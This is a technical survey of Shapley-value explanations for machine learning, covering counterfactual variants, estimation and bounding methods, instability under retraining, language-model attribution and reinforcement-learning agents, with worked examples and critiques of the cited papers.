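The value function causes the problem in Marques-Silva and Huang's example, which leads them to conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. A different value function removes the problem. Let a coalition's payoff be 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, only coalitions that contain $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ have a payoff of 1, so each of those features gets 1/3 and $x_1$ gets 0.

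An irrelevant feature always gets 0 in this game. Any coalition that guarantees the prediction contains an abductive explanation, and that explanation doesn't include the irrelevant feature, so the coalition would still guarantee the prediction without that feature.

However, this game gives a coalition no credit unless it guarantees the prediction, so a coalition that leaves the prediction unchanged for 99.9% of inputs has the same payoff as the empty one. The game's Shapley values are also hard to compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) explains that finding one abductive explanation takes a number of logical checks proportional to the number of features. Computing exact Shapley values for this game could require a check for every coalition.

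### Finding the nearest different result

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant an actual input that would have had a different result. In its usual form, it is the closest such input:

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')\neq h(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs or the effort of moving from one to the other, and $x'$ must be feasible. For instance, if the second one-feature model approved only outputs above 0.9, the nearest approved input to 0.5 would be just below 0.316. The applicant learns which way to change the input and by how much, neither of which follows from the attribution of +1.08.

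Vidal and Ferry list further properties that make a counterfactual useful. It should change only a few things, all of them within the person's control, describe a plausible person, and still work if the input or the model changes slightly. Many methods search for a counterfactual by following the model's gradients, but they can miss an easier change or find no valid input when one exists. Methods that encode the whole model as an optimisation problem can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, and have worked particularly well for collections of decision trees.

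Even a change proven to be the smallest that would alter the decision depends on how the distance measure compares, say, a year of education with a larger deposit. A single counterfactual also shows only one way to get a different result, which may not suit the applicant, and a list of a hundred is hard to use. Several researchers have therefore used Shapley values to summarise a set of counterfactuals.

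### Counterfactuals as the reference group

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) introduces CF-SHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the reference inputs. In the paper's experiments, these are the 100 training examples most similar to the applicant among those that got the other prediction. The attributions then explain why the applicant did worse than similar people who succeeded.

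Attributions from this comparison still don't show which way to move a feature. CF-SHAP therefore adds a direction for each feature, from the applicant's value towards the counterfactuals' average. In the one-feature example, suppose the reference is an approved input at 0.3, where the output is 0.91. The attribution at 0.5 is now −0.16 instead of +1.08, and the direction is down.

Albini and colleagues compared explanations by simulating how rejected applicants might use them. Each applicant changed only the few features that counted most against them, in the directions the explanation suggested, until the prediction changed. An explanation scored better if it required smaller changes, measured in percentiles of the training data. The tests used up to 4,000 rejected cases from each of three datasets, two about loans and one about wine. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP scored better than SHAP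 with three standard reference groups more often than it scored worse.

Some of that advantage may have come from the directions in which features were changed. Ordinary SHAP doesn't supply directions, so the researchers gave it one per feature for everybody, based on correlations in the training data, while CF-SHAP's were specific to each applicant. The test also depends on assumptions about how people respond to explanations, and no real applicants took part. All the models were collections of decision trees.

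CF-SHAP also averages over its reference inputs, so it can lose information that a single counterfactual would give. If half of the similar successful applicants asked for shorter loans and half for longer ones, their effects on the loan length's attribution may cancel, even though either change would have led to approval. Moving towards an average of approved inputs doesn't guarantee approval either, because the model may reject that average.

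The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't directly cover CF-SHAP, because it assumes the reference distribution is fixed before models are compared, whereas CF-SHAP runs the model to choose its reference inputs. There is therefore no guarantee that CF-SHAP works or that it fails.

### When a simple count is enough

A set of counterfactuals can also produce importance scores without a Shapley calculation, by counting how often each feature changes. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, work out when the two approaches agree. To make the approaches comparable, they use the predicted class instead of the model's score as the Shapley payoff, and they count each feature change as $1/c$ when a counterfactual changes $c$ features.

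The results are then identical if every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of its changed features to their original values brings back the original prediction.

In the paper's example, a model with six binary inputs outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. All six inputs are 1, and the counterfactual changes the first five to 0.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ |
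|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |

The count gives $x_5$ as much credit as $x_1$, although the model never uses $x_5$. The Shapley values give them different credit. But most of the changes were unnecessary, since changing $x_1$ alone would have been enough. The other maximally sparse options are to change $x_2$ and $x_3$, or $x_2$ and $x_4$. (The paper instead lists $x_1$ with $x_2$, and $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$, which are the abductive explanations that keep the output at 1.) For each sparse option, both methods divide the credit equally among the features that change.

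The Shapley calculation is useful here mainly for discounting unnecessary changes. This fits experiments on three datasets by Albini and colleagues. When they made the counterfactuals maximally sparse, the rankings based on counts changed more than those based on Shapley values. The rank correlations between the old and new rankings were 0.03 to 0.77 for counts and 0.43 to 0.84 for Shapley values.

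This approach also gives a sensible answer in Marques-Silva and Huang's example. The three nearest counterfactuals each change a different one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so each of those features gets 1/3 and $x_1$ gets 0, as in the game based on guarantees.

Sparse counterfactuals can describe implausible people because they change very few features. When the predicted class is the payoff, a change that moves an applicant from far below the threshold to just below it has no value by itself. Neither the count nor the Shapley values show how far a feature has to move.

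### Letting the user choose the comparison

Two people with the same data may want different explanations. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) describes two patients with identical medical records and a high predicted risk of diabetes getting worse. One won't eat less carbohydrate and the other won't eat less fat, so the paper compares each patient with a different reference group. Body mass index ranks first for one and blood pressure for the other, and these rankings point to different diets.

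Watson calls the group that fits a person's question the relevant subspace. The user defines it by choosing the outcome to compare with, any features to hold fixed, and how the remaining features may vary. The user also supplies beliefs about the possible outcomes and a utility for each combination of action and outcome. The method calculates Shapley values for several candidate groups and picks the one whose explanation leads to the action with the highest expected utility. Watson calls this requirement rationality and adds it to the usual Shapley axioms.

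People can rarely state their beliefs and utilities this precisely, and Watson allows them to rank the explanations informally instead. More seriously, an explanation can score well just by being persuasive. In one of Watson's examples, a defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of a risk-scoring algorithm for racial bias. Suing is worth 5 if the algorithm is biased and −1 if it isn't. If the defendant thinks bias is 50% likely, suing has an expected utility of 2. An explanation that raised this belief to 80% would raise the expected utility to 3.8, even if the algorithm were not biased.

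Watson considers a similar objection, that users might search for whatever explanation they prefer. He replies that some searches will find no matching cases, that small groups should produce visibly uncertain results, and that users have to state which comparison they chose. Those safeguards make a biased search easier to notice, but the expected utility still doesn't measure accuracy.

The method's benefit is clearest in Watson's example of Ruth, a loan applicant. Her predicted chance of success is 73%, the threshold for approval is 74%, and the average prediction is 70%. An ordinary Shapley explanation would therefore show why her prediction is slightly above average, but she wants to know why the bank turned her down.

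Watson compares her instead with successful applicants from a similar demographic group. Her age counts most against her, at −0.168 on the model's log-odds scale, but she can't change that. The loan's length, about double the group's average, comes next at −0.115. The amount she asked for counts slightly in her favour, at +0.061, although it is above the group's average. Watson concludes that a shorter loan could get her over the threshold. The attribution makes that a reasonable first thing to try, but it doesn't show how much shorter the loan would have to be, or whether shortening it would be enough. Running the model again with a few shorter loans would show both.

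## Whether the same decision gets the same explanation twice

If Ruth's bank explains her rejection twice, it may get two different sets of attributions, even with the same value function and reference group. The software may have estimated the Shapley values from a random sample. The model may give random outputs, as language models usually do. Or the bank may have retrained the model in between. More computation reduces sampling error and can average out random outputs, but it can't remove differences caused by retraining.

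### Estimating from a sample of coalitions

Computing exact Shapley values requires a payoff for every coalition of features, and sixty features form more than $10^{18}$ coalitions. The structure of decision trees allows exact shortcuts, but neural networks in general have no such structure. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that computing exact values for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

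The simplest estimate averages a feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of joining orders. In the switch example, the model returned $x_1=2$ and ignored $x_2=4$, and the exact Shapley values were 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. In a single random order, $x_2$ gets 2 if it joins before the switch and 0 if it joins after, while $x_1$ gets 1 or 2, respectively. An estimate from one order therefore ranks the ignored $x_2$ first a third of the time. With 100 orders, the estimate for $x_2$ has a standard error of 0.1, and halving that error requires four times as many orders.

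Following each order with its reverse works much better here. The input $x_2$ joins before the switch in exactly one of the two orders, so its contributions are 2 and 0, which always average 1. Any such pair gives exact values for all three inputs.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this kind of pairing helps in general. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part, where $\bar C$ is the set of players outside $C$:

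$$v_{\text{odd}}(C)=\frac{v(C)-v(\bar C)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(C)=\frac{v(C)+v(\bar C)}{2}$$

In the even part, a coalition and its complement have the same payoff. A player that joins $C$ in one order joins everyone else outside $C$ in the reverse order. Its two contributions in the even part are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The Shapley value therefore depends only on the odd part, and sampling each order with its reverse removes the noise that comes from the even part.

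Kernel SHAP's regression looks for one number per feature such that the sums of these numbers fit the coalitions' payoffs as closely as possible. The fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly, and a coalition of $\ell$ out of $n$ features has the weight

$$w_\ell=\frac{1}{\ell\,(n-\ell)\binom{n}{\ell}}$$

If the regression includes every coalition, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. With only a sample, interactions between features can distort the fit. Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, reduces this distortion in three steps:

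1. Sample coalitions together with their complements.
2. Fit decision trees to the payoffs to find the strongest interactions.
3. Run the regression with those interactions included, keeping only the ones that belong to the odd part.

OddSHAP was tested on eight prediction tasks with 14 to 101 features. With about 100 sampled coalitions per feature, it had the best average rank of 11 methods. With 10,000 coalitions, its mean squared error on seven of the tasks was 6 to 62 times smaller than that of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP. Since these are squared errors, a typical error in an attribution was about 2.4 to 8 times smaller. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP has too little data for its regression and uses the decision trees alone.

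### Bounds on the exact value

A single estimate doesn't show how far it is from the exact value. For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues instead calculate lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain it. Their method starts with all coalitions in one group. It bounds the feature's marginal contribution across the group by tracing ranges of possible values through the network, layer by layer. If there are several groups, it adds up their bounds:

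$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\Delta_B^{\text{low}}\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\Delta_B^{\text{high}}$$

$\Lambda_B$ is the total Shapley weight of the coalitions in group $B$. To tighten the result, the method splits a group in two, according to whether another feature is present, and calculates new bounds for each half. It stops splitting a group once the group's lower and upper bounds meet, even if the group still contains millions of coalitions.

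This can save a lot of computation. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers divided an image into 64 squares, which form more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. The method found the exact values in 34 seconds on one graphics processor because many coalitions had the same payoff. Networks trained on tables of data were harder. The times below are medians, and the percentages are the uncertainty on either side of the midpoint, relative to the network's output.

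| Data set | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | Not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

The standard program for exact values, which goes through every coalition, ran out of memory beyond about a million coalitions. The new method also has limits that depend on more than the number of features. It couldn't produce tight bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60 features.

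Bounds can determine how features rank before the exact values are known. If one feature's lower bound is above another's upper bound, further calculation on the same model and reference inputs cannot reverse their order. If the ranges overlap, the order is still uncertain, and a margin of 10% may leave many features unranked.

Even exact values depend on which reference inputs the analyst happened to draw. The tests on tables of data used 100 reference inputs, and a different 100 would have given slightly different values. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured this effect for a neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 features (435 pairs). They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value 20 times, using a new reference sample each time, and called a pair unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. With 50 reference inputs,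 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200, 4% were.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This complicates the Shapley calculation, because a coalition no longer has a single payoff.

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) studied the problem by asking GPT-4.1 mini for the most likely disease given a list of a patient's symptoms. They treated the symptoms as the players. For each coalition, they sent a prompt with only those symptoms and used a second model to score how similar the answer was to the original one. A symptom gets credit if including it brings the answer closer to the original.

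When the answers are random, the attributions may not add up to the total. With two symptoms, A and B, the calculation adds half the payoff of A alone to A's attribution and subtracts half from B's. If the program runs the prompt with only A twice and gets payoffs of 0.6 and 0.8, the two halves don't cancel, and the sum of the attributions is off by 0.1.

Storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it makes the attributions add up and saves model runs. But Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model seem less random than it is. Deleting the stored answers and starting again would give attributions that also add up but could be quite different.

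Averaging several answers per coalition makes the attributions more stable, because the average estimates the expected payoff. Each answer is still compared with the original one, so the attributions still explain the answer the user received. If the model names a different disease next time, that answer needs its own explanation, and a change in the attributions is not necessarily an error.

When answers are random, a symptom that has no effect can also get credit. Naudot and colleagues list the null player axiom as satisfied, but they mean that a symptom gets zero if adding it never changes the observed payoff. Two random answers often differ slightly even when the added symptom is irrelevant, so that symptom can get a small attribution by chance.

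Naudot and colleagues compared methods that need less computation with a full Shapley calculation that used new model answers every time. The version that reused stored answers agreed with the full calculation most consistently. Both use the same formula, so the differences between them came from randomness in the answers. Removing one symptom at a time was much faster, but its agreement with the full calculation varied more. The main tests used one model at a low randomness setting, so attributions may vary more in ordinary use.

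*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a payoff that doesn't require new answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can calculate how much the probability of the answer the user received depends on each token in the prompt. The method is not presented as a Shapley calculation. It scores one prompt token at a time, so two tokens with the same information could both score low, like the inputs in "1 OR 1". But a Shapley calculation could use the same probability as its payoff, which would remove the randomness that comes from drawing new answers.

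*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids random sampling by calculating attributions for a simpler model, which predicts a token by looking up similar passages. This lookup makes exact Shapley values efficient to calculate, but they explain the language model only to the extent that the simpler model behaves like it.

### Why retraining changes the ranking

Retraining can change explanations far more than sampling error does. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data from different random starting points. For 87% of feature pairs, the order of the two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When they kept one network and changed the 50 reference inputs, 11% of pairs flipped that often.

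They also prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties if retraining can reverse the order of two features:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair.

The proof starts with two models, one that gives income a larger attribution than savings and one that does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, say income above savings. If the ranking is also stable, it must put income above savings for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

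It is harder to show when retraining produces such a disagreement. Caraker and colleagues consider two correlated features that play interchangeable roles in the data, and a training method with no built-in preference for either. Swapping the two features in any trained model gives an equally accurate model with their attributions swapped. Retraining is therefore equally likely to rank either feature above the other, unless their attributions are tied.

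A small random difference can grow in gradient boosting, a popular way to build collections of decision trees, because each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one used in the first tree gets most of the credit, since less error remains for the other to reduce. Random forests train their trees independently, so this early advantage doesn't carry over.

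Correlated features can keep a stable order if their importance clearly differs. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order differed in 48% of comparisons among 50 boosted-tree models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order differed in only 2% of comparisons.

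Some of this instability came from comparing different patients, because each model was trained and tested on a different split of the data. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the training and test sets, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. With the same data and no random sampling of rows or features, all 50 retrained models gave identical rankings.

The researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10% of the models. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

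Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative, because 20 models can miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But checking many pairs also creates false alarms. They calculate that a pair whose order changes in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a data set had 30 such pairs and their results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%. The survey therefore shows that unstable pairs are common in these data sets, but it doesn't show that 68% of rankings are unreliable.

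### From global rankings to single cases

These results concern mean absolute SHAP values, which average over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that a feature's attributions in single cases vary between models at least as much, on average, because ups and downs in different cases partly cancel in the mean. Their argument assumes that the random variation between models is independent of which cases are explained.

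Larger variation doesn't always reorder features more often, though. Suppose income has an attribution of 10 and savings 1 for half of applicants, and the reverse for the other half. Both features have a global average of 5.5, so a tiny change after retraining can reverse the global ranking. No applicant's own ranking would change, because the gap of 9 is too large. The argument therefore also requires the gap between the features to be about as small in single cases as it is between their global averages.

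That is plausible for features that measure nearly the same thing, such as a nucleus's perimeter and area. Caraker and colleagues also found the problem directly in single cases. They simulated loan decisions with several correlated kinds of income, and for 43.2% of the denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on which of 25 retrained models was used.

### Averaging over many models

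Caraker and colleagues' remedy is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It trains $M$ models separately and averages their attributions:

$$\bar\varphi_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_m)$$

Here $\varphi_j(f_m)$ is the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ in model $m$. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same.

If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value as $M$ grows, and DASH reports a tie. The averages are exactly equal only in the ideal case where each feature takes the lead in the same number of models. Otherwise a small random difference remains, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues propose treating two features as tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

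On simulated data, using 25 models kept changes in the order of correlated features below 1% in one test. In another test, the rate was 3–4%, compared with 16–19% for single models. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance, $M$ is the number of models and $\sigma$ is how much the difference typically varies between models. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei were harder to separate, with $\Delta/\sigma$ at about 0.15.

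| Models averaged | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed changes in order | 45% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Predicted by the formula | 44% | 32% | 23% | 14% |

The 0% result at 50 models is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had trained only 50 models, so there is only one possible average over 50 different models and no second one to compare it with. According to the formula, reducing this pair's error rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

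Besides requiring extra training, DASH loses information about the model that made the decision. Suppose a hospital's model relies on perimeter and hardly uses area. An average over retrained models may report the two as tied, which reflects what such models tend to learn but describes the hospital's model poorly. If someone averaged a single patient's attributions this way, the average could even include models that would have diagnosed that patient differently.

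A developer looking for a fault in the deployed model needs that model's own attributions, even if they would change after retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting them with a warning that they are unstable. A researcher who wants to know which measurements help predict cancer has more use for attributions averaged across retrained models. For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues also suggest reporting the group's total importance, because retraining mostly shifts credit among the features in the group.

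## Explaining one action of a reinforcement learning agent

Heuillet and colleagues studied games in which the players were whole agents and the payoff was the reward of an episode, and concluded that Shapley values can't justify a precise action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) set up a separate game for each state of a single agent. The players are the features the agent observes in that state, such as the distance on a road sign. They called the approach SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) and extended it in 2025 to explain the agent's behaviour, its outcome and predictions of that outcome.

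### Three games for one state

The behaviour game explains the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A coalition's payoff is the probability to expect if the agent knew only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

$\pi(s',a)$ is the probability of the action in state $s'$. The weight $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$, out of all the time it spends in states that match the known features. The formula is the conditional value function again, with the states the agent visits as the data. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy limited to those features has a lower mean squared error in predicting the agent's action probabilities.

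The game uses probabilities because most actions have no numerical order. If a program numbers left, brake and right as 1, 2 and 3, the average of left and right is brake, which is meaningless. Some earlier researchers ran SHAP on action numbers like these.

The outcome game explains the expected return from $s$. The agent knows only the features in $C$ whenever it is in $s$, and sees everything elsewhere:

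$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C)=E_\mu[G_t\mid S_t=s]$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ in state $s$ and the agent's normal policy in every other state. Any change in return therefore comes from what the agent does differently in $s$.

The prediction game explains an estimate of the expected return, $\hat v^\pi(s)$, which may come from the agent or from someone watching it:

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

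In this game the agent always acts with full information. Only the person or program making the estimate knows less.

### A car at two junctions

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the games with a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each sign has an arrow and a distance. The first points right and gives 10 miles, so the car turns right. The second points left and gives 2 miles, so the car turns left and arrives.

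How much credit the arrow deserves for the right turn depends on what the car would do without it. One car uses only the arrow and picks a direction at random if it can't see an arrow. Another car also treats "10 miles" as a reason to turn right, so either feature is enough. The table shows each car's probability of turning right at the first sign.

| | Uses only the arrow | Either feature is enough |
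|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrow known | 1 | 1 |
| Distance known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the arrow** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of the distance** | **0** | **0.25** |

For the first car, the arrow adds 0.5 whether it joins before or after the distance. For the second car, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. But both cars always turn right at this sign, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them drive.

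SVERL's formula is conditional, so it gives the second answer even if the car's program never reads the distance, because "10 miles" appears only where the car turns right. The marginal version would give the first answer for that program. Beechey and colleagues allow the marginal version but prefer the conditional one, partly to avoid impossible inputs and partly because they think learned models tend to use every input at least a little.

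With SVERL's formula, the arrow and the distance always get equal values in this example. Each action costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, which gives these values for each feature:

| Game | First junction (right, 10 miles) | Second junction (left, 2 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The outcome values are zero at the first junction because turning left would have led to the destination by an equally short route. The sign explains why the car turned right, but the turn made no difference to how well the car did. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Turning left has a return of 9 and turning right has a return of −1, so a random choice has an expected return of 4. The two features share the difference of 5 between turning left and choosing at random.

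The prediction values are the ones that cancelled out in the earlier example of signed averages. The expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Each differs from the average of 8.5 by 0.5, and the prediction values divide that difference between the two features.

### Why predictions don't explain performance

Several researchers had applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which estimates its expected return. Beechey and colleagues (2023) show that these attributions don't explain how well the agent performs. In one example, an agent crosses a small grid where the best move is north from every square. Its expected return is 8 from the two squares in the starting row and 9 from the two squares in the next row. Learning that the agent is in the starting row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But an agent that couldn't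 see its row would still go north and have an expected return of 8, so the row gets 0 in the outcome game.

The reverse happens in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The agent plays X against a perfect opponent, and with best play every game is a draw, which has a return of 0. In one position the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent must block or lose. The predicted return is 0 in every position, so all nine squares get a Shapley value of 0 in the prediction game. In the outcome game, the opponent's two marks get the highest values, because the agent would be less likely to block if it couldn't see them.

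### Three guesses in Mastermind

Beechey and colleagues also follow a complete episode of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess it learns how many letters are in the right position and how many are correct but misplaced. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each wrong guess and 0 for a right one. In this episode the code is AB.

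The agent's first guess, on an empty board, is AA. In the behaviour game, the features of the empty bottom row get large positive values, because an empty bottom row means that no guess has been made yet, and the agent always opens with AA. The same features get large negative values in the prediction game, because the expected return is lower at the start than later. In the outcome game their values are zero, because every opening guess is equally good.

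**The agent's second guess is BA.** The clue shows that one letter was in the right position, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive value for behaviour and for outcome because it helps the agent choose a guess that could be right. Its prediction value is negative because the agent can expect a return of only −0.5 with two codes left, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only BB and an expected return of 0.

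The agent's third guess is AB, the only code left. The previous guess and its clues get high values in all three games because they identify the right action, that action earns the best possible return, and they show that the best return is now certain.

BA was wrong, so the return from the second guess onwards was −1 instead of the expected −0.5. If the code had been BA, the return would have been 0, but the Shapley values for the second guess would have been the same, because they explain the guess using what the agent could see at the time, and the payoff is an expected return over both possible codes.

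### The averages that remain

SVERL doesn't average its values over states, so it can explain a particular action where Heuillet and colleagues' method could not. It still averages over coalitions, and it fills in hidden features from states that the agent visits across many episodes. (For behaviour and prediction, this is also why averaging the values over all those states gives zero.)

These other episodes can affect the explanation of a move. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent starts in square 1 or square 2 of a small grid with equal probability. It moves east from square 1 to square 2, which has the same $y$-coordinate, and north from every other square.

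In square 2, the agent moves north and can expect a return of 7. The outcome game gives the $y$-coordinate a value of about −0.17. This value is negative because an agent that knew only the $y$-coordinate could not rule out being in square 1, so it would be more likely to waste a move going east. But an episode that starts in square 2 never includes square 1. If all episodes started in square 2, the agent would go north from every square it visited, and the $y$-coordinate's value would be 0. The explanation would therefore change even though the agent, the square and the move stayed the same.

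The behaviour game also explains a probability, not the particular action drawn from it. Suppose an agent turns left 70% of the time in some state and right 30% of the time. The Shapley values for turning right divide up the difference between 30% and the agent's average probability of turning right. They are the same whichever way the agent turns. Given these probabilities, the turn depends on a random number, which no feature of the state explains.

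### Larger problems and plausible stories

Exact Shapley values are practical to calculate only for small problems, especially because each coalition's payoff is an average over states. The outcome game is the hardest, because it requires evaluating a slightly different policy for every combination of state and coalition. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the payoffs and Shapley values for all states at once. They could calculate exact values for a version of Mastermind with 53 states and eight features, and the mean squared error of their estimates there fell below 0.01.

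They also applied the method to versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The number of training updates stayed about the same as the problem grew, but they couldn't check the resulting estimates against exact values. A low training error for the second network shows only that it reproduces the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

Even exact values are easy to misread. Beechey and colleagues warn that the values don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, and that people tend to come up with their own explanations for them. In a game of Minesweeper, for example, some unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome values. One possible explanation is that seeing those squares unopened makes the agent more likely to open them. The researchers tested this by calculating how each square affected the probability that the agent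 would open it. The effect was positive, which is consistent with this explanation, but the outcome values alone could not have confirmed it.

An example from Beechey and Şimşek's larger version of Mastermind shows how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong. An agent is about to make its fifth guess at a four-letter code of As, Bs and Cs. Its second, third and fourth guesses get the most credit for its choice, and its first gets almost none. Beechey and Şimşek call the first guess redundant because the next three establish that the code contains one B and three Cs.

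But those three guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the first guess, AACA, separates them. Its clue shows one letter in the right position, and since the code has no A, that letter must be the C in third place. The code is therefore CCCB, which the agent guesses next.

The low value for the first guess may be an error in the estimates. Or the later guesses may already carry the same information, because the agent tried the B only in positions that the first clue allowed. The explanation doesn't show which is true.

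### Why one action instead of another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL doesn't directly explain why an agent chose one action over another in the same state. They propose counterfactual Shapley values, which divide up the difference in expected return between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

$$v(C)=Q^C(s_C,a^*)-Q^C(s_C,a)$$

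$Q^C(s_C,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy, for an agent trained with only the features in $C$. In simple environments, Shi and colleagues instead compare the expected returns from the states that the two actions lead to. They also average the results over all the alternatives to show what favours the best action in general.

The objection applies to the outcome game, which gives each feature one value per state, whatever the alternative actions were. It is weaker for the behaviour game, because each action has its own set of values and we can subtract one set from another. In one of Beechey and colleagues' grids, the agent moves clockwise around four squares, each with a number and a colour. The agent is in square 3, which is green, and moves north. In square 4, which is also green, it moves west.

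| | Square number | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Value for moving north | +0.625 | +0.125 |
| Value for moving west | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Difference | +1 | 0 |

The colour raises the probability of both moves equally, so the number alone explains why the agent went north rather than west.

This subtraction works because of the linearity axiom:

$$\phi_i(v_{a^*}-v_a)=\phi_i(v_{a^*})-\phi_i(v_a)$$

The same axiom applies to Shi and colleagues' method. In their two GridWorld tables, every counterfactual value equals the difference between the two actions' ordinary Shapley values, apart from rounding. In one square, for instance, the ordinary values are 4.25 and 10.75 for the best action and 6.5 and 9.82 for the next best. The differences, −2.25 and +0.93, match the counterfactual values in the table. Averages over several alternatives also follow from linearity. The method is therefore a way to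 choose a useful comparison, and it needs no new kind of Shapley calculation.

The axiom gives this result only if both calculations treat absent features the same way. If one calculation used different retrained agents or reference states, the difference between the two sets of values would partly reflect that change.

Shi and colleagues' numbers would still differ from those of a SVERL-style game, because they train a new agent for every coalition. Beechey and colleagues reject this approach for explaining an existing agent. An agent trained with fewer features solves a different problem, and its strategy may bear little relation to how the original agent would act with less information. Retraining measures how useful a feature is for learning the task, which may be what a designer choosing sensors wants to know.

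### Tests in GridWorld, FrozenLake and Taxi

Shi and colleagues' first test used a grid where the best move is always to the right. In the top left square, the row has a value of 0 and the column has a value of +2 when moving right is compared with moving up. Averaged over the three alternatives to moving right, the column's value is between 2.1 and 3.7 in all nine squares, and the row's is between −0.8 and +0.4. This fits the intuition that the column should matter more than the row for a move to the right.

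Shi and colleagues say that ordinary Shapley values can wrongly make the row look more important. For the bottom left square, they quote 5.5 for the row and 3.5 for the column, but their table lists those numbers under the second-best action. For the best action, the ordinary values also rank the column above the row in all nine squares.

In FrozenLake, an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. In one square, the best move is south, and moving north would leave the agent where it is. Comparing these two moves gives an attribution of +0.12 to the first coordinate and +0.93 to the second. The paper lists this square both as (0, 2) and as [2, 0], so it is unclear whether most of the credit goes to the coordinate that moving south changes.

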